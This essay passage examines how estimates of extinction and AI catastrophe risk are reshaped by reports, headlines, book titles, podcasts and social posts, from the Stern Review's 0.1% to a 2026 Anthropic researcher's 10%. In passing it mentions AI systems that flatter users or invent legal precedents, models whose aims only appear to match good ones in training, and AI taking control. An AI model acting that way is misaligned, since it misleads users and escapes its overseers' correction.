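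Ten years later, Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues (2016) used the number in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*. They worked at the Global Priorities Project and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the report also carried the name of the Global Challenges Foundation. In *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, the risk communication consultant Peter Sandman describes how the report presented the number. The body of the report said that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, and other passages made clear that nobody can estimate this risk reliably. But the designers gave a whole page to a two-sentence pull-quote, an extract in large type. Its first sentence repeated "suggested". The second called Stern's assumption an estimate, beginning "If this estimate is correct" and going on to the comparison with car crashes.

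On 29 April 2016, The Atlantic published *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely*, by Robinson Meyer. Its subtitle quoted the second sentence of the pull-quote from "a typical person" onwards and added "says a new report". This left out the "if", leaving an unqualified claim that the average person's risk of dying in an extinction event is over five times the risk of dying in a car crash.

In a paragraph preserved on a blog, the uncorrected version of *Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely* presented the 0.1% as the risk of extinction "due to climate change—or an accidental nuclear war", and said that the Stern Review had "estimated" it. But Stern's team had used 0.1% as an assumption about shocks unrelated to the choices about climate change that it was discussing. The same paragraph credited the 9.5% to the Global Challenges Foundation, so readers seemed to have two authorities, although the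 9.5% was the same 0.1% assumption compounded.

### How other outlets retold the car-crash claim

The numbers for car crashes were sound. According to the Atlantic article, one in 9,395 people dies in a crash each year, or about 0.01%, and one in 120 Americans dies in one over a lifetime, or 0.83%. Dividing 0.1% by the yearly figure gives a little over nine, so the report's "more than five times" was cautious given its premise, though other writers were less cautious with the ratio.

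On the day the Atlantic article appeared, Harthorne (2016), in *Death by Human Extinction Far More Likely Than by Car Crash*, told readers of the news site Newser that they were nearly 12 times more likely to die in a human extinction event than in a car crash. The figure seems to come from dividing 9.5%, the risk of extinction over a century, by the risk of dying in a crash over a lifetime, so it compares risks over different periods.

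Harthorne also wrote that a "human extinction event" is one that kills 10% or more of humanity. That was the report's threshold for a global catastrophe, whereas Stern's assumption was about the end of the whole species. In a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, the average person has a 10% chance of dying. If 9.5% were the chance of a disaster of that size, the average person's chance of dying in it would be 0.95%, only slightly more than the 0.83% for cars. The claim that extinction is several times deadlier than driving holds only if 9.5% is the chance that everyone dies.

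In the Fortune article *Don't Worry About Car Crashes, You're Just Going to Die*, Geier (2016) wrote that the Stern Review "believe" there is a 0.1% chance, and wrongly converted 1 in 120 to 1.2%. On the technology forum Slashdot, HughPickens.com left out Stern in the summary *Global Catastrophe, Even Human Extinction, Isn't All That Unlikely*, and presented the 0.1% as the Global Challenges Foundation's own estimate of the risk from climate change or accidental nuclear war.

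Unlike some coverage, Vice's *The Looming Extinction of Humankind, Explained*, by Phil Torres and Peter Boghossian, says openly that the calculation rests on an assumption which the Stern Review "stipulates". Yet the article opens by stating the car-crash comparison as fact and later says that "the best current estimates" support it. Readers could see the word "stipulates" in about the second paragraph and still believe the figure was an estimate.

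A critic on Tumblr identified the mistake. Sandman reports that the Global Priorities Project then published errata that accepted the criticism and linked to it, and asked The Atlantic to change its article. The magazine rewrote the text and added a note admitting that it had presented a modelling assumption "as a vetted scholarly estimate". The note gave the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year, ten times the correct figure of .001.

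Geier's and Harthorne's articles carry no correction. The journalist Faye Flam wrote a piece about the affair for Bloomberg News, but on 17 May the editors decided not to run it because they thought their readers had lost interest in the Atlantic article, which was then 18 days old.

Sandman thinks journalists often mistake the inputs and outputs of models for forecasts. In 2004 an economist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention fed assumptions about a fairly mild flu pandemic into a computer program, which gave a range of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. Many news outlets reported this range as the number of deaths the agency predicted from bird flu.

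### Many answers, one percentage

Vice supported its case with a "2008 survey of experts" that put the chance of human extinction this century at 19%. The organisers of a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford had passed round an informal questionnaire asking attendees for their best guesses, so the respondents were not a random sample of experts. An archived encyclopedia article, *Global catastrophic risk*, gives the same 19% with a warning that the results probably reflect the participants' biases.

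The surveys of AI researchers that AI Impacts runs are much larger and more careful, but a journalist still has to choose one number from them. In the 2023 survey, the group that answered the question about losing control of AI had a median of 10% and a mean of 19.4%. Grace and colleagues also report that, depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The 51% must belong to the loss-of-control question, because no other extinction question had a median as high as 10%. Four accurate headlines could therefore come from this one set of answers:

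- The typical AI researcher sees a 10% risk of catastrophe.
- AI researchers put the risk at 19% on average.
- Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% risk.
- Nearly half of AI researchers put the risk below 10%.

Saying that the median estimate was 10% is almost the same as saying that half of researchers see at least a 10% risk, since a median of 10% means that at least half of the answers were 10% or higher. But "at least" suggests that many of the answers were a good deal higher, which the median can't show. If five researchers answer 10% and five answer 1%, half of them see at least a 10% risk, although nobody sees more than 10% and the mean is 5.5%.

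Campaigners preferred the version with "half", which goes back to AI Impacts' 2022 survey, where the median answer to the loss-of-control question was also 10%. In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology, used it in a popular talk, *The AI Dilemma*. They mentioned extinction but left out the question's alternative, "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In a New York Times essay the same month, they and the historian Yuval Noah Harari asked readers to imagine boarding a plane when half of its engineers say there is a 10% chance it will crash.

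The essay did mention disempowerment, but it described the respondents as more than 700 academics and researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". AI Impacts had contacted people who had published at two academic conferences, and many of them had no connection with those companies. Like "ChatGPT creator", the description made the people giving the warning seem closer to the product. About 700 people took part in the survey, but only 162 answered the question that produced the 10%.

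The press has sometimes chosen a lower number. When the 2023 results came out, New Scientist's headline gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction. This was the median for the more general question and the lowest of the well-known figures, though the headline again left out disempowerment.

Readers can also mistake a percentage of people for a probability. In the Fortune article about Christiano, Bove added that 36% of researchers said that entrusting AI with important decisions could lead to "nuclear-level catastrophe", and credited a Stanford University survey. Stanford's annual report on AI had only repeated the result of a 2022 survey of researchers who work on language, which asked whether it was plausible that AI decisions could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could well agree, so the 36% measures how many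 researchers think the danger is worth taking seriously, not how likely they think it is.

Switching between summaries can create a false trend. The median answer to the general question was 5% in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys. But if a writer took 5% from the 2022 survey, 10% from the 2023 survey, and 14.4% from the paper published in 2024, the risk would seem to have nearly tripled in two years. The 10% is the median for a different question, and the 14.4% is a mean rather than a median.

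### Objections to the surveys

Critics of these surveys object first to the low response rate, 15% in 2023, because people who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. Of those who responded, 51% answered 10% or more to the loss-of-control question. Among everyone invited, the share could be anywhere from about 8%, if none of the people who didn't respond would have answered that way, to about 93%, if all of them would have. Neither extreme is believable, but the survey's own data can't rule them out.

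Grace and colleagues reply that they offered to pay participants and wrote an invitation with few clues about the questions, so that people without a special interest in AI risk would also take part. These sensible precautions make it less likely that fear of extinction determined who answered. They can't remove the problem entirely, because a survey about the future of AI will always appeal more to people who like thinking about it.

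The other objection is to the wording, because the median answer was higher for the loss-of-control question than for the more general one. The same gap appeared in the 2022 survey, and AI Impacts said then that it might be due to chance, or that a specific story can seem likelier than a vague one. Chance now looks like the weaker explanation, since the gap appeared again in 2023 with larger groups. If a specific story does raise people's estimates, the "half of researchers" figure is partly a result of how the question was worded.

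### Which mistakes began with the source

A journalist working only from the podcast could have kept Christiano's range and condition. An editor at The Atlantic could have seen from the pull-quote alone that the subtitle had dropped the "if", and checking the arithmetic would have caught the error in Geier's 1.2%. The news outlets are responsible for these mistakes. The Independent is also responsible for leaving out the 10–20%, even though the 50% it printed was a real quotation.

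Meyer is less to blame for calling the 0.1% an estimate. The report had already used that word in its largest type, and the evidence against it was in a technical appendix to a ten-year-old document about climate economics. Sandman thinks Meyer almost certainly never noticed the difference between a suggestion and an estimate. The Tumblr critic and the Global Priorities Project disagreed about how far the mistake was motivated, but both traced it to the report rather than to journalists.

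Christiano also made the figures easier to misreport by giving two in one answer and using "doom" without defining it. Even in the written breakdown, Christiano labelled the 9% as "extinction" when adding up the 46%, although the line it came from was about the death of most humans. A reader pointed out that such terms were ambiguous, and Christiano agreed that the wording had been imprecise.

The surveys limit how precise even careful reporting can be. The phrase about respondents who gave "at least a 10% chance" is in the abstract of Grace and colleagues' paper, so a reporter who uses it is following the source. New Scientist could have added "or severe disempowerment" to its 5%, but it couldn't have said how much of the 5% was extinction, because AI Impacts had asked about the two outcomes together.

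## How publishers use odds to sell books

A book keeps its title for decades, while most headlines disappear within days. Booksellers, libraries and reviewers all copy the title, so whoever writes it has a lasting influence on how people understand the estimate in the book.

The author normally proposes a title, and the editor discusses it with the publisher's sales and marketing staff. Many contracts give the publisher the final decision on both the title and the cover design. The publisher's staff also write most of the publicity text, including the blurb, which is the short description on the jacket and on retailers' websites. A company that publishes the book abroad may change any of this for its own market. Famous authors have more power to refuse these decisions.

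Odds are useful in a book's title, subtitle, cover design and blurb. A figure such as "50-50" is short enough to print large or to open the blurb, and customers can understand it without knowing the subject. The date an estimate refers to, the condition it depends on and the exact outcome it covers take a sentence or more to explain, and a cover rarely has room for that.

### The missing question mark

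In 2003 Martin Rees, a Cambridge cosmologist and Astronomer Royal, published a book on what might go badly wrong in the 21st century, from nuclear terrorism and engineered viruses to a takeover by superintelligent machines. Rees's title was *Our Final Century?*, but William Heinemann dropped the question mark for the British edition, and Basic Books published it in the United States as *Our Final Hour*.

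Rees has complained about his publishers' changes to the title ever since. In June 2003 he told Newsweek that the American publishers had "hyped-up" the title, according to a copy of the interview in ARTelevision's forum post *Welcome to the World's Final Century!* (2003). He called the American title stupid in an interview with Matthews, *Questions and answers with Martin Rees* (2012). In a 2014 lecture printed in the New Statesman, he said that his own publisher had deleted the question mark, and he joked that the Americans had wanted "Hour" because they seek instant gratification.

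Campbell's (2003) review of *Our Final Century* doesn't quite fit Rees's later account. Campbell recalled a radio discussion in which Rees agreed that he should perhaps have added a question mark, as if leaving it out had been his own decision. But notices from before publication support Rees's account. *Not so secret story* (2003), a diary item in Times Higher Education on 11 April, gave the title with a question mark. So did the author note under Rees's article *A planet on the brink of oblivion* (2003), published on 18 April, 13 days before the book came out. Heinemann had presumably printed the book by then, so both notices probably used an older announcement.

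Without its question mark, *Our Final Century* means that humanity won't last beyond 2100, which is a far stronger claim than even odds and one Rees never argued. *Our Final Hour* also dropped the time limit, though Basic Books put "in this Century" near the end of a very long subtitle.

At least one reviewer pointed out the lost question mark at the time. Tickell (2003), in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, wrote that the publishers "clearly want to make our hair stand on end". He expected this to work only up to a point, because many readers would remember failed forecasts of the apocalypse. He also wrote that the American title had originally had a question mark too, which Rees does not mention in his own accounts.

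### Which subtitle the book had

Writers who discuss Rees's estimate often mention a British subtitle, "The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival". It is hard to establish whether Heinemann printed this subtitle on the book, because the records conflict even for single editions.

Sources disagree about the British subtitle of *Our Final Century*. Tickell gives the 50-50 subtitle for the Heinemann hardback, and Edge, a website on which scientists write about their work, gives it as the British subtitle without specifying an edition. But Campbell, who recorded the same hardback's ISBN and page count, gives a question as the subtitle, as does the philosopher A. C. Grayling in *Apocalypse Now*, a review for the Literary Review. Sources also disagree about the 2004 Arrow paperback. Penguin's page for *Our Final Century* (2004) has the 50/50 subtitle, while a library record for *Our final century*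 has a question about civilisation.

| Edition | Subtitle | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|
| Heinemann hardback, 2003 | The 50-50 Threat to Humanity's Survival | Tickell |
| Heinemann hardback, 2003 | Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century? | Campbell, Grayling |
| Arrow paperback, 2004 | The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival | Penguin |
| Arrow paperback, 2004 | Will Civilisation Survive the Twenty-First Century? | Library record |

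The printed books probably had the questions as their subtitle. Library cataloguers normally copy a subtitle from the title page, and Campbell seems to have had the hardback. Publishers send advance information to shops and reviewers months before publication, when a subtitle can still change. The 50/50 version may have come from that information and never been removed from the databases. Alternatively, the jacket and the title page may have differed. Either way, Heinemann's staff seem to have thought the odds would help sell the book, and its current publisher still lists it with the 50/50 subtitle.

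If both subtitle questions are genuine, someone changed "the Human Race" to "Civilisation" for the paperback, which made the subtitle match what Rees had written. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Rees co-founded, still combines the two questions in its listing for *Our Final Century*.

### From civilisation to the human race

In the sentence from the book that Tickell and others quote, Rees gives "our present civilisation on earth" no more than an even chance of lasting until the end of the century. A civilisation can collapse while billions of people, or at least many millions, survive.

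Publicity writers in Britain and the United States turned Rees's odds on the survival of civilisation into odds on the survival of the species. The British blurb, which an Australian bookseller reproduces under the title *Will the Human Race Survive the Twenty-First Century?*, gives "our species" only a 50/50 chance. The Hay Festival, where Rees spoke that year, used almost the same sentence in its 2003 listing for *Our Final Century*. The American publisher's synopsis of *Our Final Hour* gives "humanity" a mere 50-50 chance and bases the argument on "unassailable science", although the odds are a personal guess about the next hundred years.

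Many journalists did the same. King (2003), in the Spectator review *Worst possible scenarios*, wrote that Rees gave humankind no more than a 50-50 chance of lasting another century. Grayling also wrote "humankind", but partly corrected this by adding that it was the chance of getting through without one or more major catastrophes. Walker's BBC profile *Sir Martin Rees* (2003), published a week before the book, opened with a 50/50 chance for "the human race" and a few paragraphs later quoted Rees on "our present civilisation". In the New York Press review *Smile!*, the reviewer started with the chance Rees gives our civilisation and, in the same sentence, called it humanity's coin toss.

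Some of these writers may have followed the blurb, and others may have treated the two words as synonyms. Walker had the correct quotation and still began with the wrong outcome, so the mistake can't always have come from failing to read the book.

Rees almost immediately corrected the impression that his odds referred to human extinction. "We won't be wiped out", he told Newsweek in June 2003, although the magazine's introduction warned that humankind might not survive the next 100 years. When an interviewer for Vision's *Our Fragile Future* called 50-50 odds of survival rather horrendous, Rees replied that he had meant the survival of civilisation and thought it unlikely that everyone would die. He described the outcome he had in mind as a setback as bad as a catastrophic nuclear war. He was therefore not softening an old prediction when he said in the 2014 lecture that he hadn't thought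 we would wipe ourselves out.

The difference in probability could be very large. Rees gave no figure for extinction in these interviews, but suppose that one in every 50 collapses of civilisation killed everyone. The chance of extinction would then be:

0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

If the chance of collapse is 50% and one collapse in 50 ends in extinction, the chance of extinction is 1%, a fiftieth of the figure in the blurb. The one in 50 is invented, and a more pessimistic reader could choose one in five and get 10%. The chance of extinction reaches 50% only if every collapse ends in extinction.

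Rees made the confusion easier. The book discusses engineered plagues, runaway nanotechnology and physics experiments that might destroy the Earth, and it ends by asking whether the cosmos will fill with life or stay as lifeless as the Earth's first seas. In *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, which he wrote to accompany the book, he imagined a world in which one person's mistake "could do us all in". Readers who remembered these passages could easily mistake the 50-50 odds for odds of extinction. Rees thought extinction was possible and worth preventing, but he gave those odds for a severe setback.

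Rees also meant something vaguer by the number than it suggests on a retailer's website. He told Vision that his 50-50 odds showed he was "very open-minded" about whether the century would go well. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they have no idea what will happen, but the phrase becomes a warning when a copywriter puts it in front of "threat".

According to New York Press, Rees had also bet $1,000 that an act of bioterrorism or a laboratory error would kill a million people by 2020. Unlike the odds on the cover, the bet specified a date, a cause and a number of deaths. But a million was less than 0.02% of the people alive in 2003, and none of the blurbs mentioned the bet.

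### Selling the author's calm

Penguin's page for the paperback combines the frightening subtitle with reviews that praise the author's restraint. The Sunday Telegraph called him "no doom merchant", and the Evening Standard wrote "Alarming, certainly, but alarmist never". Penguin chose the passage from Grayling's review that calls the book lucid, calm and well-informed. It also chose a line from the Sunday Times that begins "The odds are small", which presumably refers to particular disasters but seems to conflict with a subtitle about a 50/50 threat.

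The Hay Festival's listing described Rees as known for caution and level-headedness just before it gave the odds. This makes commercial sense because customers have no reason to pay £17.99 for a warning that anyone could give, but the same warning from the Astronomer Royal is news. The forum user who copied out the Newsweek interview made the same point, writing, "Here's a guy with papers to prove it."

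An author's reputation makes an extreme figure more valuable to a publisher, but Rees's expertise was in a different subject. He told Newsweek he was writing as a scientist in general, not as a specialist. His training in astronomy helped with asteroids, one of the few threats with good statistics, but his 50-50 estimate was mostly about terrorism, biology and war.

### Toby Ord's one in six

Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, which Bloomsbury published in Britain in March 2020, has a more precise estimate than Rees's but a less alarming cover, with the subtitle *Existential Risk and the Future of Humanity*. Inside, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in six and breaks it down by cause. He puts the risk from AI that doesn't share human aims at one in ten, more than all the other causes combined. Natural disasters add almost nothing.

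These numbers are Ord's own best estimates, and he warns that the true value for each danger could easily be three times higher or lower. For AI, that means anything from about 3% to 30%. The estimates also allow for people taking the dangers more seriously in future, and Ord writes that he would have given higher figures if he had assumed no change. They cover every kind of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, though a disaster that killed most of humanity doesn't count if the survivors eventually recover.

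Rees's and Ord's numbers can't be compared directly. A nuclear war that destroyed present civilisation, followed by a recovery over several centuries, would count towards Rees's 50 per cent chance of disaster but not towards Ord's one in six, so someone could accept both estimates. A reader who saw only "50-50" in 2003 and "one in six" in 2020 might conclude that the risk had fallen by two-thirds.

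Ord's estimate has some of the same commercial advantages as Rees's. One in six is the chance of losing a round of Russian roulette, a comparison Ord makes himself. The number became the best-known part of the book even though Bloomsbury kept it out of the title and subtitle.

The Evening Standard called Toby Ord's The Precipice startling and rigorous. In the Spectator, Tom Chivers praised Ord for anticipating counterarguments, and Bryan Appleyard in the Sunday Times admired the science but doubted that any book could change humanity's course. The book came out as Covid-19 was spreading around the world, and in April 2020 the New Yorker wrote that it seemed made for the moment. Its reception is therefore not evidence of how a sober book on extinction would do in normal times.

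### A title with no percentage

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. Both are from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has worked on AI risk for more than 20 years. "It" is artificial superintelligence. The title implies a 100% chance that everyone dies if someone builds such an AI, though it states no odds.

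The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* keeps its main condition, unlike the headlines about Paul Christiano's 50%. It leaves open how likely anyone is to build superhuman AI, so readers still have to multiply by that chance to get the overall chance of extinction, as they do with Geoffrey Irving's 50%. Someone who expects governments to ban superhuman AI could accept the title and still think extinction unlikely. The condition matters to the book's authors as much as the prediction does, because they want such a ban.

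The book's title leaves out other conditions too. In an interview with Greenberg (2025), *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Soares limited the claim to AI that people build soon, with anything like today's methods and poor understanding of how these systems work. He said that nothing in principle prevents people from making an AI that does good, but that it would be "very surprising" if superhuman AI arrived within 5 to 20 years and things went well. A very surprising outcome is still possible, so the book's title presents a high probability as a certainty.

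People often hear Soares as saying that the risk is tiny but so terrible that it deserves attention, and he told Greenberg that he and Yudkowsky had used the title to prevent this misunderstanding. He pointed out that the book isn't called "If Anyone Builds it, There's a Tiny Chance We All Die". His defense answers the charge that the title exaggerates to attract buyers. Rees's publishers claimed more than he believed, whereas Soares told Greenberg in his first answer that building superhuman AI soon would be a death sentence. He also spoke of the title as his and Yudkowsky's own work, so it is unlikely that a publisher imposed it on them.

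A title can represent its authors' views fairly and still mislead readers about the evidence. Soares's case rests largely on analogies, such as humans evolving a taste for sugar and later inventing junk food, and on cases in which present AI systems flatter users or invent legal precedents. Greenberg objected that newer models seemed to be under better control than older ones. Soares replied that this would be true whether the models had acquired good aims or only aims that happened to match good ones in training, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. His reply is reasonable, but the conclusion still depends on how far one trusts the analogies. The title "Everyone Dies" doesn't indicate that people disagree about this.

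This book's subtitle also changed between countries. The American subtitle, *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, restates the title's claim, while the British one, *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*, presents the book as an argument.

Reviewers disagreed mainly about whether to believe the argument. In the Guardian, David Shariatmadari found the book clear but its conclusions hard to accept, while New Scientist's Jacob Aron thought it very readable but fatally flawed. The book reached the New York Times bestseller list, so its uncompromising title didn't put buyers off. However, the authors and their supporters had encouraged advance orders, which concentrate sales in the first week, when they most help a book reach the list. Interest in AI was also much greater than when Rees or Ord published.

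### Whether alarm sells books

Publishers act as though alarm sells, and they have a strong incentive to know whether it does. But Rees told Newsweek that his idea hadn't been especially popular with them, because readers don't want to be too depressed. Heinemann and Basic Books may have exaggerated his title because they worried that the subject would put readers off. Readers who would avoid a long, gloomy book about risk might still pick up one that promised a thrill.

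The most useful comparison is between two of Rees's own books. *On the Future* (2018) covers much of the same ground as the 2003 book but has a calm subtitle, *Prospects for Humanity*. His new publisher, Princeton University Press, promoted it as a "provocative and inspiring look at the future of humanity". In *The perils of not thinking ahead*, Stanley (2019) told readers of Physics Today that the book was really about how badly people plan for the future, rather than about predicting it. A New Statesman reviewer thought Rees strangely untroubled by the idea that machines might replace us.

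The calmer book got plenty of attention. Rees had left the old odds out of it, but some journalists used them to introduce it. Vox's headline for its interview about *On the Future* gave humanity a 50-50 chance, although the text by Illing (2018), which Rees's centre reposted as *Vox interviews Martin Rees*, correctly applied those odds to civilisation. Illing also reported that Rees called himself a techno-optimist. Undark went further in introducing its own interview, *On Humanity's Tenuous Future*, recalling that the earlier book had given humanity only a "marginal" chance.

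This suggests that a memorable figure helps an author get press coverage for years, but it doesn't show that the figure sells more copies. The little sales evidence for *Our Final Century* comes from a second-hand dealer, who lists a third impression from 2003. Heinemann must have printed the hardback at least three times by the end of that year, so demand probably exceeded its first estimate. But the printings may have been small, and King's review shows that Rees already had admirers from three earlier books on cosmology. The American synopsis claims that the argument "struck a chord with readers", but publishers say similar things about most books.

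A proper test of how a title affects sales would need the same book sold under different titles. Publishers can't easily run the A/B tests that news sites use, because they normally print one title for each country. Rees's book comes close, since British and American readers bought much the same text as *Our Final Century* and *Our Final Hour*. Even with full sales figures, a comparison would have to allow for an American population nearly five times larger, different publishers and publicity budgets, and the fact that Rees was much better known in Britain.

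The available sales data are too limited to show whether alarming odds sell more books than calm ones. Publishers could learn more by testing different covers in online advertisements before printing, as some already do for other books, but they have little reason to publish the results.

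## How podcasts and social media ask for figures and spread them

In a two-hour podcast, a guest can explain details that a book cover leaves out, such as which outcome a figure covers, by what date and on what conditions. The guest can also partly retract the figure. But many people see only the episode's title, picture and short description, and never listen.

### A question for every guest

Hosts of some programmes now routinely ask guests, "What is your p(doom)?" Doom Debates, a YouTube show and podcast, is named partly after the term. Its host, the software engineer Liron Shapira, started it in mid-2024 and thinks there is roughly a 50% chance that advanced AI kills everyone within our lifetimes. In *Would You Consider Supporting Doom Debates?*, Shapira says the show's mission is to "lower P(Doom)" by building a media institution for debate about extinction. The producer, Ori Nagel,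 is a public relations expert who previously worked for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. The show is therefore partly a campaign, and asking for a number suits it because a guest who names one has accepted that the question deserves an answer.

Shapira told a group of trainees that his show, *Doom Debates*, goes out once or twice a week. The transcript of one episode has a "P(Doom) Reveal" near the start, and Play Podcasts, a directory, lists a livestream from May 2026 that featured a seven-year-old's p(doom), presumably not for its accuracy. The show's listing also includes a call-in episode with a segment on whether to reframe the p(doom) question, so Shapira has at least considered the question's faults.

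An episode title can advertise a change in a figure as well as the figure itself. In June 2025 the blogger Liam Robins published an article that put his p(doom) at 3.38%. Shapira interviewed him and gave the second half of the conversation a title announcing that his p(doom) doubles at the end. According to Shapira's list of segments, Robins went from 3% to 8%, which is more than double. One segment argues that this is a huge change if one compares odds instead of percentages. Odds divide the chance that something happens by the chance that it doesn't:

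3 / 97 ≈ 0.031

8 / 92 ≈ 0.087

0.087 / 0.031 ≈ 2.8

The same 2.8-fold rise in odds would take someone from 50% to about 74%. A change in odds shows fairly well how far an argument has moved a person, but not how worried that person now is, since Robins still saw a 92% chance of no such disaster. The title left out both of his figures. About a year later he raised his estimate, again given to two decimal places, to 17.42%.

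Shapira doesn't always advertise his guests' highest estimates. The title of his interview with David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, includes Duvenaud's estimate of 85%. Andrew Critch, another guest, also gave 85%, but Shapira presented that episode as a debate about whether extinction would be fast or slow.

Lex Fridman, a computer scientist who hosts long interviews with researchers and executives, has a wider audience and no campaign to run, but p(doom) comes up on his programme too. In June 2025 he discussed it with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and Fridman put his own estimate at about 10%. The published transcript has a separate chapter for the topic. Lists of well-known estimates now include Fridman's 10% but no figure for Pichai.

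### The 70% on The Diary Of A CEO

On 13 July 2026 The Diary Of A CEO, a general-interest podcast hosted by the entrepreneur Steven Bartlett, published an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI employee and the lead author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the near future of AI. The title and description of the episode, *OpenAI Whistleblower FINALLY Speaks* (2026), attach his 70% estimate to three different outcomes, none of which is quite the one he meant.

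| Where the 70% appears | What it is a chance of |
|---|---|
| Title | AI "going horribly wrong" |
| Opening of the description | "Human extinction" |
| Further down the description | "Catastrophe", with odds "as high as 70%" |
| Kokotajlo's explanation in the interview | A very large catastrophe in which AI systems take control |

The last line comes from Hamamoto's analysis of the interview for the Japanese company TIMEWELL. Kokotajlo corrected himself on this point during the recording, but Hamamoto writes, without giving a count, that many people still came away believing in a 70% chance of extinction. The mistake is in the description, which somebody presumably wrote after Kokotajlo had made the correction. Hamamoto instead blames the title, which is only vague.

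The chapter on the odds of extinction begins about 41 minutes in and lasts less than seven minutes, roughly 6% of the episode. Listeners have to reach it to learn what the 70% means, but the first line of the description takes only a few seconds to read. Other websites copy such descriptions automatically or without checking them. Black Country Radio, a local station in the English Midlands, has the extinction version on its site.

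Clips lose qualifications in much the same way. A one-minute clip from a two-hour recording has room for a question and a percentage, but it leaves out a definition given five minutes earlier or a correction made two minutes later unless the editor adds it. Reporters who write up an episode make the same choice when they select which sentences to quote, as they did with Paul Christiano's two answers in 2023. The full interview stays online with its qualifications, but people who saw or heard the number elsewhere have no particular reason to look for it.

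### Coxon's post and Hubinger's reply

A post on X is already as short as a clip. On the evening of 8 September 2026, Pacific time, a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

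Coxon gave no percentage. The figure came later that night from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He called the risk from present models low, but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

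Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic research team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026). Joe Benton, also an Anthropic researcher, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

The thread received about three-fifths of its first five days' views on the first day. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, an Associated Press report, put the count at more than 100 million views at 5.23 pm Eastern time on 9 September, less than a day after the thread was posted. *Scoop*, an Axios interview with Coxon from the same day, put it at over 115 million. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, reported that it passed 150 million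 on 10 September. On the morning of 13 September, the thread had 169 million views, 790,000 likes and 164,000 reposts, according to the blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*.

These counts are of views, and X can count the same person more than once. It also counts a view when the post appears on a screen, even if the person doesn't read it. Huamani nevertheless wrote that the posts had reached more than 100 million people. There was roughly one repost for every 1,000 views. The counts are also for Coxon's post, which contains no probability, so the 169 million views should not be attributed to Hubinger's 10%, although many people saw that figure too.

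### What outlets did with the 10%

News coverage reported Hubinger's estimate more accurately than most. PinkNews, a site for LGBT readers that doesn't specialise in technology, kept the outcome, the time limit and the words "more than" in *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). So did Fox Business in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*. Hubinger's estimate was easy to report because it fitted into one line and already included a date and an unambiguous outcome, whereas Christiano's 2023 figures took a paragraph to explain.

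None of these headlines included the remark about present models. Fox Business put it far down its article. The British radio station Gaydio and the Bahraini site GDN Online included it in their second sentence, and GDN Online also pointed out that Hubinger hadn't explained how AI would wipe people out. A reader who missed the remark could easily have thought that Hubinger was afraid of the chatbots people already use.

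Some coverage changed the date by which the researchers thought extinction could happen. Coxon had written "by the end of the decade", which means about 2030, and Hubinger "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) merged the two, reporting that three researchers warned AI could destroy humans "this decade". The summary of paddo's post also gives Hubinger's 10% as the risk for "this decade". If the risk were the same every year, a 10% chance over ten years would be only about 4.4% by the end of 2030, so moving the date to 2030 more than doubles the estimate for the next four years. Hubinger probably doesn't think the risk is the same every year, but he gave no figure for 2030.

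"More than 10%" is also only a lower limit, so someone could have written it whether they believed 11% or 60%. Nolan called it close to the result of AI Impacts' 2022 survey, in which the median researcher gave 10% for the loss-of-control question. But that question had no ten-year limit and included disempowerment, so Hubinger's estimate is considerably more pessimistic.

Scribner, at Axios, made the estimate sound smaller by writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. The phrase is accurate but far too weak for what Hubinger had written, since it would also cover a one-in-a-billion chance. The words "shook the world" in the same sentence restored some of the alarm.

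Other reports left out the figure. Huamani's first version for the Associated Press didn't mention Hubinger. The next morning's version, *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), mentioned only that two current employees had agreed with Coxon. Fortune published it under a headline about what Coxon saw "in 3 years of working at the lab", although he had worked at Anthropic for four months and spent the rest of the three years at OpenAI. The headline made Coxon seem a more impressive witness, as the "ChatGPT creator" headlines had done for Christiano.

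Hubinger had given a forecast that he obviously hoped would prove wrong, but the computer scientist Cal Newport presented it as a threat in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. "Threatened" implies that Hubinger wanted to frighten somebody into doing something. Newport also treated the replies as an admission by people who were building something they thought might kill everyone and didn't intend to stop, and a reader could understandably be angry about that.

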